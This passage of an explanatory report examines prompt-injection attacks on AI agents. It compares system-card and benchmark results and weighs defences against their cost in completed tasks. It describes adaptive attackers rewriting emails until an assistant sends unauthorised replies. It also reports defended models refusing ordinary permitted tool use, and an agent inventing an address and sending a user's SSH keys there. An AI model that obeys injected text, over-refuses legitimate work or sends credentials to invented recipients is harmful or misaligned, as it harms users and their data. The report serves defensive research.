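The formula is too pessimistic every time because it assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to attack. In fact, attackers break some quickly and fail to break others in all 200 attempts. For a given average success rate, this variation lowers the share of scenarios that an attacker can eventually break.

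Opus 5's computer-use result is the extreme case. The attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The model therefore failed about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13, although the published average is about half a percent. If a user's task resembled the scenario that failed, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success within ten independent attempts. Users cannot easily tell whether their task resembles it, because Anthropic does not describe that scenario.

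### The 2026 system cards

System cards are the most detailed public source on recent models, but they are easy to misread because some figures give the share of attempts that succeed and others give the share of scenarios with at least one success. The second share is always at least as large as the first. In the browser test, for example, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 63% of scenarios.

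The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Anthropic built the browser test itself. The extra safeguards are mostly "probes", classifiers that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the newer browser test, the safeguard is "auto mode", which adds a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. For the Gray Swan benchmark, the two figures are the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt and the chance that it succeeds within 15.

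| Model | Surface | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no extra safeguards | Scenarios broken, no extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser, older test | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% | 0.08% | 0.77% |
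| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, newer test | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | Computer use | 200 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
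| Mythos 5 | Browser, newer test | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 200 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | Browser, newer test | 10 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
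| Opus 5 | Browser, newer test | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | – | – |

All these results are with thinking on, except the Opus 4.6 browser figures with safeguards. The Opus 4.6 rows come from the February card and the rest from the July card, in which Anthropic compared Opus 5 with older models on the same tests. Only the July rows are safe to compare with one another. The browser test changed completely between the two cards, from 389 scenarios to 129 that Anthropic chose so that the model would always see the attack. In coding, Opus 4.6 had a perfect score and Opus 4.8 had 7.03%, which could mean that the newer model was weaker, that Shade had improved, or both.

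With auto mode on, Opus 5 failed in none of the 129 browser scenarios. This result attracted the most attention, and The Decoder headlined its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without auto mode, Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios. Auto mode also reduced Mythos 5's failures from 71 to zero and Opus 4.8's from 81 to one. Auto mode's classifiers therefore account for most of the near-zero results in the browser, so the test is better evidence about layered defences than about training.

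Auto mode has one layer of defense for incoming text and another for outgoing actions. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers independently, but the two may still fail on the same attacks.

The Gray Swan benchmark is the only test in the July card that compares different companies' models. Gray Swan built it with the two government institutes and several AI companies, using 1,130 attacks that people had written against earlier targets. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best result for another company's model, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

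The gap is large, but these attacks are a fixed list that nobody revised against Opus 5, so Nasr and colleagues' objection to all such lists applies to the 2.0%. Anthropic cites their paper on this point and treats the Shade and browser tests as better evidence. In the coding test, though, Shade had also learned its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic used it to test the new ones.

If the firm's email assistant received 200 injections in a year, each about as effective as those in the benchmark, the owner would expect fewer than one success every two years at Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, there would be about six a year. This calculation excludes forged invoices that contain no instructions, because the benchmark doesn't measure them.

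Comparison is difficult partly because most companies report less than Anthropic does. VentureBeat compared safety documents in the first half of 2026. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside apps. Google gave no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta gave results from AgentDojo. None of the three showed how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. Anthropic's poor results therefore don't show that its models are worse than those of a company that has published no results.

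### Are more capable models harder to manipulate?

Raghavan and Schneier's trilemma suggests that an agent cannot be fast, capable and secure at once. If so, more capable models should be easier to manipulate. Attacks did succeed more often against more capable models in the 2024 AgentDojo tests, but probably because weaker models fell for the injected instructions and then failed to carry them out.

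The competition shows no such pattern. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31), and with so few models it could easily be chance (p = 0.3). GPQA Diamond is also only a rough measure of how well an agent handles email.

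Equally capable models can differ in how well they resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet 8.5% of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for the small Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is.

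The July card supports them and shows that more capable Claude models are not always more resistant. Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5. Without safeguards, though, Sonnet 5 failed in only 9 of the 129 browser scenarios, compared with 71 for Mythos 5. It also did better than Opus 5 in coding and in the browser. When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is true of the Gray Swan benchmark and of computer use, but not of every test in the card.

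Opus 5 is much more capable and much more robust than Opus 4.8, which came out about two months earlier. This is good evidence that a developer can improve the two together. But a more capable model is not necessarily more robust, so a company that chooses a model by capability alone could easily end up with one that is easier to manipulate.

### What a near-zero result establishes

A test can record no successful attacks mainly because the attacker is weak, as happened in a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on. The attacker, Shade, at first never succeeded. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger version, which succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time with one attempt and in 78.6% of scenarios with 200 attempts.

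Grading can also change the measured success rate of attacks. When Opus 4.5 came out, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5, after working with Gray Swan to correct grading errors. Part of the difference may come from the choice of attacks, because Anthropic also stopped reporting direct injections.

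Even when a strong attacker never succeeds in a well-graded test, the true failure rate may be above zero. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of those an agent will meet, zero failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower that limit to about 0.2% per attempt, but attempts in the same scenario are too similar to justify this. Real attackers also look for scenarios that the testers left out, so the random-sample assumption does not hold for them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most testers can do is try hard to break it and fail.

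Anthropic replies that its tests are harsher than real life in other respects. Its attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up and risks detection with each failure. This argument is fair for an agent inside a company that watches its logs, but weaker for a consumer product, which an attacker can buy and practise on.

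A week after the release, Bruce Schneier called the Gray Swan results interesting and wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection "is impossible in the general case", but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The July figures support his second claim but cannot settle the first. A reader objected that the paper Schneier had linked to was about jailbreaks and that models with a different architecture might not have the weakness.

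The firmest conclusion is that Opus 5 resists attacks much better than Opus 4.8. On the same tests and against the same attackers, the share of attack attempts that succeeded without safeguards fell by a factor of about 12 in coding, 13 in computer use and 8 in the browser. An attacker now needs far more tries or far more skill. That may be enough to let an agent work alone if its mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. It is not enough for an agent that can make large payments or send out confidential files, because Opus 5 without safeguards still failed in some scenarios in every setting.

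Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from companies it works with. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations, including the browser test, and the other two used an attacker from Gray Swan. Outsiders have tested related systems with mixed results. Thousands of attempts on an email assistant running Opus 4.6 failed, but Johann Rehberger reported an 80% success rate against auto mode in Claude Code, using a malicious file instead of a classic injection. Neither outside test repeated the July ones. For earlier models, Anthropic also paid members of the public to attack the latest version directly, which is closer to the conditions a real attacker would face. It was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the model's card.

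## What do defences cost in completed tasks?

Even the models that best resist injection sometimes fail, so a careful developer will add other defences, but these also block some legitimate work. How much they block depends on both the defence and the tasks researchers choose for the test.

### Reading a utility-security plot

Researchers often compare defences on a scatter plot, with one point per defence. One axis shows the attack success rate and the other shows utility. A perfect defence would sit in the corner where the agent completes every task and no attack succeeds.

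Suppose one defence has utility *u*₁ and attack success rate *a*₁, and another has *u*₂ and *a*₂. The first dominates the second when

*u*₁ ≥ *u*₂ and *a*₁ ≤ *a*₂, and at least one of the two is strictly better.

In Costa and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against policy checks, with or without FIDES, but the agent completed more tasks on average with FIDES. Adding FIDES is therefore better than using the checks alone on these measures. The unprotected agent completed still more tasks but fell for many attacks, so the choice between it and FIDES depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

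A useless defence can also be undominated. An agent that refuses every request has zero utility and a zero attack success rate, so no defence that lets any attack through can dominate it.

Task completion can differ a great deal depending on whether an agent is under attack. Ma and colleagues report that the MELON defence lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on AgentDojo from 65.8% to 58.1% without an attack. Under attack, MELON lowered it from 43.2% to 24.6%, because it flagged legitimate tool calls as well as hostile ones.

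### Costs that the plot leaves out

Li and colleagues, who designed ToolFence, report that it lowered utility on AgentDojo by only 2.0 percentage points with Qwen3-max as the agent. Defences also take time. On the runs they timed, Li and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.63 times for ToolFence and 12.95 times for CaMeL. If these are multiples of the unprotected agent's running time, a one-minute task would take under two minutes with ToolFence and about 13 minutes with CaMeL.

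The defences also use additional tokens and models. Token use is especially high in the FIDES-based design for computer use. ROPE calls a language model only once per task, to set the rules, but in its main tests that model was Claude Opus 4.8, while the agent was often the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

A plot of completed tasks doesn't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asked the agent to send his linked SSH keys, which are login credentials, to a colleague whose address was in his inbox. A defence called PFI hides untrusted content from the model that plans the work. Because that model could not see the address, it invented a plausible one and sent the keys there. The benchmark records this as an incomplete task, just as it would if the agent had stopped and asked for help.

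### The Autonomy Tax

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports the most alarming figures on how much defences reduce task completion. Li and Zhao tested StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, three defences that train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The underlying models were all small and open: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Each agent attempted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with a limit of ten steps per task. There were no attacks, but the researchers added a phrase that resembled one to about 30% of the tool results. They examined the first step separately because the model has read only the system instructions and the user's request by then, so a failure there cannot be a reaction to anything in an email or a file.

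| Model | Defence | First steps that failed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

StruQ models mostly failed by writing tool calls that the harness could not parse, while SecAlign models failed by refusing. When the user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder, the SecAlign version of Llama-3 replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. The harness treated each refusal as an error and asked again until the model ran out of steps. SecAlign on Mistral-7B correctly checked a bank balance, then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer the user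 had requested.

Li and Zhao conclude that this kind of training teaches models to react to surface features, such as suspicious words, and leaves agents "fundamentally unreliable".

### How far the result extends

The table contains exceptions to that conclusion. StruQ on Llama-3 failed most of its first steps, but its task completion rate was only six percentage points below the base model's. SecAlign on Mistral-7B failed fewer first steps but completed almost no tasks. A bad first step is a poor predictor of whether the agent will finish, since some models recover on the second try.

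The completion figures are doubtful too. Li and Zhao say they count a task as complete only if the agent finishes with the correct result. But in every row of their results, the completed tasks and those that ran out of steps add up to 100%, which would mean that no agent ever finished a task with a wrong result. Llama-3-8B's completion rate of 86.6% is also slightly higher than the average that GPT-4o, a far more capable model, achieved in Costa and colleagues' tests. Li and Zhao may have counted every task that the agent declared finished.

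Li and Zhao's version of SecAlign also differs from the original in a way that could explain the refusals. In the original, the preferred reply does what the user asked and ignores the injection. Li and Zhao made their own 30,000 training pairs. In the one they print, the user asks for a file's contents, and the preferred reply warns about hostile instructions without listing any of them. A model trained on many such replies will probably learn to refuse.

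Meta-SecAlign, which Meta itself trained and released, completed one percentage point fewer tasks than the baseline. Even that comparison is inexact, because the baseline is Llama-3-8B and Meta-SecAlign uses Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers put tool results in the separate "input" role that Meta intended for them, completion rose to 89.7%, three points above the same baseline. Using this role requires identifying only which text came from a tool, which the harness can always do. This answers the researchers' objection that a developer would have to know in advance which text is hostile.

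Li and Zhao also report that the training made models less secure. Llama-3 refused 82.7% of attacks in a special test set without SecAlign and 26.7% with it. However, a large drop was almost certain, because the researchers picked 160 of the set's 289 attacks on the grounds that a base model had refused them and a defended model had not. They acknowledge that the set shows what kinds of failure occur, not how common they are. Many of the attacks also resemble jailbreaks, which StruQ and SecAlign were never meant to stop, such as a request for harmful material that the user presents as research for a novel.

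The researchers expect the same problem in larger models but tested none above 8 billion parameters. Their results are good evidence that careless training can ruin a small model's ability to use tools, and that developers who test only single replies will miss the damage. The results are weak evidence about models like Opus 5, whose makers train tool use and resistance to injections together.

### How easy tasks flatter a defence

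AgentDojo may understate as well as exaggerate how many tasks agents fail to complete because of a defence. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo's tasks let a defence look good by taking shortcuts.

One shortcut is for the agent to plan every action in advance. If the user asks it to pay a bill stored in a named file, it can plan to read the file and then send the money. A defence that forbids the agent from departing from its first plan blocks most attacks and loses few tasks, because by the researchers' count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. The count depends on how such tasks are defined, since Costa and colleagues classed more than six tasks as data-dependent in the banking setting alone.

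Another shortcut is to ignore every instruction from outside sources. AgentDojo's emails and web pages rarely contain instructions that help with the task, but real ones often do. For example, a checkout page might tell the customer to log in first, and an agent that ignores this cannot buy anything.

AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan partway through and to act on at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks average 7.1 steps, 33 tools and about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps, 20 tools and between one and two applications in AgentDojo.

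Benchmarks can also understate how well defences work. Ma and colleagues examined the tests for attack success in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and found faulty tests for three attacker goals. One goal was to make the agent download a hostile file, but the test only checked whether some file existed at the download location. It therefore counted an agent as compromised if the agent failed to download the hostile file and then saved a harmless one there. The researchers corrected all three tests for every defence they compared.

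### Eleven defences and ROPE on harder tasks

Ma and colleagues ran ROPE and eleven other defences on both benchmarks. The table shows their AgentDyn results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and the benchmark's standard attack, which was not adapted to the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 35.7% | 49.6% |
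| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 50.0% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 36.7% | 35.4% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifier | 45.0% | 19.4% | 33.7% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 11.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses tools in advance | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
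| CaMeL | Writes a program in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | A model writes a permission policy | 6.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance, and a model judges departures | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| PFI | Hides untrusted content from the planner | 15.0% | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive values came from | 36.7% | 29.4% | 0.3% |

For every row except Prompt Sandwiching, ROPE and CaMeL, another row is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. CaMeL is an exception only because it completed no tasks and so did nothing wrong. Small gaps mean little, since each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.7 percentage points. Prompt Sandwiching's apparent gain over no defence is two tasks.

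The choice between Prompt Sandwiching and ROPE depends on how the harm from a successful attack compares with the value of a completed task. Suppose that one task in a hundred meets an attack of this kind. Over a hundred tasks, Prompt Sandwiching completes about 13 more than ROPE but lets through, on average, about a third of an attack more. ROPE is then the better choice if a successful attack does more harm than about 41 completed tasks are worth. If a thief could take £2,000, ROPE is better when a completed task is worth less than about £49. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat Prompt Sandwiching more than 95% of the time on other tasks, and at that rate the threshold would fall from about 41 completed tasks to 14.

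### Why the ranking changes

The defences rank differently on AgentDojo, where Ma and colleagues report that Progent and DRIFT also keep utility high and attack success low. On a subset of AgentDojo tasks, with no attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 73.7% with Progent, the same as with no defence, and 65.8% with ROPE. On AgentDyn, Progent's figure fell to 6.7%, far below ROPE's.

The change comes from tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads. In one AgentDyn task, the user says that John has sent an email about updating a code repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions, without mentioning any of the steps. DRIFT had fixed its plan before the agent opened the email, so it refused the first command as a departure from the plan. PFI had masked the sender's name, and the agent reported that it could find no email from John. ROPE, which does not fix the order of steps, checked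 the sensitive values in each call, and the agent finished the task.

ProtectAI's classifier cannot easily tell a helpful instruction from a hostile one, and removing both left the agent unable to continue. With this classifier, GPT-4o-mini completed 47.4% of tasks on AgentDojo but 1.7% on AgentDyn. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute Progent's decline to the larger number of tools, which makes it harder for a model to write an accurate policy.

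ROPE has the opposite problem on AgentDojo, where many tasks resemble the electricity bill payment that it refused to make. DRIFT may allow such payments, at greater risk.

CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn should be read with some caution. CaMeL's program cannot add steps after reading something unexpected, so AgentDyn is close to the worst possible test for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL reduced task completion much less for the strongest models than for the average model, and the newest models Ma and colleagues tested it with were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

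### Who ran the comparison

ROPE's designers ran these tests themselves, and three of the five also helped build AgentDyn. Two of those three also worked on DRIFT, so they had less reason to make DRIFT look bad. Li and colleagues likewise tested their own ToolFence. Researchers who want a new defence to succeed usually spend more time tuning it than tuning its rivals, even when they try to be fair.

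ROPE's lead also depends heavily on the strong model that sets its rules. When GPT-4o-mini both set the rules and acted as the agent, ROPE completed 12 of 60 tasks (20.0%) with no attack, compared with 11 for DRIFT. ROPE still let through fewer attacks (1.6% compared with 3.2%), but it lost most of its advantage in utility.

Ma and colleagues also used an automated attacker that revised its text against each defence. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, this raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%, while the rate against ROPE stayed at 0.2%. But the attacker had only six rounds of revision, and it did worse than the standard attack against the unprotected agent (52.6% versus 61.8%). A stronger attacker might raise the success rate against several of the other defences much further.

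Some of the low utility comes from the agents rather than the defences. Across both benchmarks, agents with ROPE failed 215 of 411 attempts at tasks with no attack. ROPE had blocked a call in only 96 of those failures. In 100 of the other 119, the same agent also failed the task without any defence. A better agent would complete more of these tasks with or without ROPE.

### Which tasks lose the most

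Defences lower task completion only slightly when the request determines what the agent should do and the sensitive values come from the user or from protected records. On AgentDojo, which has many short tasks close to this description, ROPE lowered completion without an attack from 65.8% to 58.9% with GPT-4o-mini and from 61.6% to 58.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. ToolFence's two-point loss is similar. Defences that check actions should also have little effect on completion when the agent only reads and reports. ROPE, for example, never blocks a read-only call.

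Defences reduce task completion more when tasks are long or involve surprises, even if the user specifies everything. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDyn's tasks by how much the request leaves open. The figures below are averages over four agent models that were not under attack.

| What the request leaves open | No defence | DRIFT | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% | 26.1% | 35.2% |
| A value, such as an address in an email | 56.7% | 24.2% | 44.2% |
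| The action itself | 37.5% | 21.9% | 15.6% |

The last row covers requests such as the one about John's email. It includes only eight tasks, or 32 attempts, of which the unprotected agents completed 12, DRIFT 7 and ROPE 5. Although the sample is small, ROPE lost more than half of the tasks that the unprotected agents completed in this row, compared with about a quarter or less in the other two. ROPE was least useful on these tasks but also most secure, as no attack against it succeeded.

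The firm's owner gives the email assistant both kinds of work. These defences should almost never stop it from paying a regular supplier at the account on file. Most of them could stop it from answering a supplier who wants the firm to log in to a new portal, download a form and return it to a different address, because the instructions for every step come from the email. The owner could prevent some failures by naming the supplier, the portal and the address in the request, but would first have to read the email.

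## Can every manipulation be told apart from a legitimate request?

Suppose the firm's paper supplier emails an invoice for £3,400, gives a new account number, and adds that the owner approved the payment by phone on Tuesday. The email, like the forged invoices, contains no command that a filter could detect. Whether the assistant should pay depends on whether the phone call took place.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, expect attackers to rely more on false claims like this as models get better at resisting familiar injections. Most defences treat prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. The two researchers think this approach misses attacks that give the agent a false picture of its situation. The approach can also block legitimate work, because a defence that stops an email from influencing the agent's actions, as CaMeL's isolation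 is meant to do, makes the agent ignore true approvals as well as false ones.

### Contextual integrity and its five parameters

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each norm, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions as well as to disclosures.

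| Parameter | Meaning for an agent | In the supplier's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | The supplier, or a thief using its mailbox |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | Whoever owns the new account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The firm, whose money it is |
| Information type | What the action or disclosure is | A payment of £3,400 |
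| Transmission principle | What authority permits it | The owner's approval by phone |

If a thief wrote the email, the stated sender, receiver and transmission principle are all false, but the payment would be proper if they were true. Many older attacks follow the same pattern. Text disguised as a system message has a false sender, and an instruction to disregard earlier instructions relies on authority that its writer does not have.

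An agent can also identify all five parameters correctly and still misjudge whether an action is legitimate. In one of the paper's examples, the sender of an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting, saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming the meeting helps the user if this is true, but if it is false, the sender is appealing to the user's interests to manipulate the assistant.

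### One observation and two states of the world

The paper's appendix gives a formal version of the argument. For the supplier's email, it needs two possible states of the world:

- In *w*⁺, the owner approved the payment by phone, and the supplier wrote the email.
- In *w*⁻, there was no call, and a thief who had broken into the supplier's mailbox wrote the same email.

Let *O*(*w*) be everything the assistant can observe in state *w*, including the sender's address and any records it can check. Suppose that the observations are identical:

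*O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻)

Any policy that chooses actions from observations must then pay with the same probability in both states. Call this probability *q*. In *w*⁻, paying is a successful attack, and in *w*⁺, not paying is a false refusal. Therefore

attack success + false refusal = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. If the assistant always makes the same choice from the same observation, it is wrong every time in one of the two states.

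If the assistant pays invoices of this kind with probability *q* = 0.1, it would pay 10 out of 100 forged ones and refuse 90 out of 100 genuine ones. Training could change *q*, but the two error rates would still add up to 100%. A list of approved accounts sets *q* to 0, so the assistant would refuse every genuine invoice of this kind.

The best value of *q* depends on how common forgeries are and what each mistake costs. If a theft costs the firm £3,400 and a wrongly refused invoice costs £20 in delay and phone calls, refusing every such email is cheaper if more than about 1 in 170 are forged. Below that rate, paying them all is cheaper, at least until thieves notice and send more forgeries.

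The mathematics is simple, but it is hard to determine how often two such states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that the theorem does not prove such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control, and which norm determines whether the action is right. The theorem also does not establish which norm is correct.

The main text makes the stronger claim that a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between doing too much and doing too little. Its informal argument is that an attacker can invent an unlimited range of situations, while each way of verifying claims covers only some of them. This is plausible for a general assistant with access to the open web, but much less so for an agent that only pays known suppliers against recorded orders.

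### How verification shrinks the problem

Suppose the owner starts recording phone approvals in a log that outsiders cannot edit, and that this and other records let the assistant correctly settle 80% of these cases. Out of 100 genuine and 100 forged invoices, it now handles 80 of each correctly. For the remaining 20 of each, it still has to use the same *q*. At *q* = 0.1, it pays 2 forged invoices and refuses 18 genuine ones. If *v* is the share of cases that the assistant can verify, the two error rates become

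attack success = (1 − *v*)*q*  and  false refusal = (1 − *v*)(1 − *q*)

Their sum is 1 − *v*, or 0.2 in this example.

This assumes that thieves do not know which claims the assistant can check. If they learn this and make only claims it cannot check, 10 of their 100 forged invoices will succeed, as many as before. But the owner can now tell the assistant to refuse every payment it cannot check. That stops all the forgeries and blocks only 20 genuine payments, compared with 100 without the log.

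The paper names three sources of evidence. One is a cryptographic signature, which shows who sent a message. Like ROPE's check on senders, it would not expose a thief who controls the supplier's account and signing key. A signature also cannot show that the supplier's message is true, since a real supplier could lie about the phone call or misremember it.

The assistant could check the claim itself against outside records, looking for the approval in the owner's log, the amount in the firm's orders, and the account number in its supplier records. This requires someone to have recorded the facts beforehand, so it helps little if the owner gave an approval in passing and never wrote it down.

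The assistant can also ask the owner, who knows whether the call took place. This settles the matter if the owner reads the question carefully, but it uses the owner's time and reduces the assistant's autonomy.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws more evidence from what the agent has already read by recording which pieces of text led to each proposed action. Before the agent changes anything, the system checks that the action follows from text it classifies as harmless and stays within the user's request. In tests on 320 attacks written to fit the surrounding task, including some that asserted a false condition, it reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. The protected agent completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack, and the defence used 1.24 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

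These results suggest that a careful system can find signs of many false claims. For example, one of the paper's imagined attacks adds a second payment that the user's request does not explain to an otherwise genuine electricity bill. The supplier's email is harder to detect because the false approval supports a payment the owner might want. If the rest of the email is consistent with that approval, the system will probably trace the evidence back to the same unverified statement.

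Siu, He and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, they argue that an agent can avoid the trade-off by considering an instruction's context as well as its words. For instance, an instruction to delete a file may be ordinary housekeeping if it comes from the user, or sabotage if it comes from a stranger. Their framework checks the source of the command, the task, the action and the flow of data, which are the same four checks that *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* proposes.

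The framework makes these checks using "oracle functions", idealised components that identify which input caused an action, where that input came from and what objective the agent is pursuing. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that perfect oracles may not exist. Their proposal does not contradict the theorem, which assumes identical observations in the two states of the world, because that assumption would no longer hold if an oracle could tell the states apart. Knowing exactly who sent the supplier's email would still not show whether the owner had approved the payment.

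The theorem applies to any decision-maker, including a person, so a bookkeeper who had only this email and could not reach the owner would do no better than the assistant. In practice, she could call the supplier on a known number, and she might have overheard Tuesday's conversation. That is a reason to give agents some of the evidence that staff already use. The paper did not test whether agents and people are equally good at judging false claims. The researchers told the model that wrote their test emails to make them convincing enough to fool a careful human reader, but they did not try the emails on people.

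### Tests with false claims of authority

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails to test existing defences. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one version, the sender claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, perhaps under a company policy, while in the other the sender says only that an automated reply would be fine.

Two of Meta's guardrail classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored all 8,400 emails. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

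The researchers had excluded the vocabulary that such classifiers usually look for, so a poor result was likely. Someone could probably train a classifier to recognise claims of authority, but it would flag true claims too, because the email alone does not show which ones are true.

The researchers also used the emails to compare Meta-SecAlign with the Llama model it was built from. The user either authorised the assistant to reply or asked it only to read and summarise, in which case it should send nothing. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

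| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claim of authority | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Meta-SecAlign sent far more unauthorised replies than the model it was based on. The false claims added only three or four percentage points to either model's rate. The larger failure was that both models often replied when the user had asked only for a summary. The researchers suggest that Meta-SecAlign's training may have targeted the form of injections, or assumed a simpler setting in which no outside text should lead to an action.

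Neither model sent any emails when tested on another 4,300 injections, which people had written for an earlier contest. However, when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, the original Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%. Training a model to ignore hostile text may therefore make it less likely to warn the user about that text.

### When the attacker could revise its claims

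In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked an email assistant that ran on the same model. The user had not authorised any replies, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent one. After each failure, a judge model explained why, and the attacker rewrote its email. The attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts in each scenario.

The attacker succeeded in 145 of 150 scenarios, or 96.7%. The original emails had succeeded in 0.67%, which is one scenario. Its first attempt was enough in 61.4% of cases. The researchers then tried the best emails on other models without changing them:

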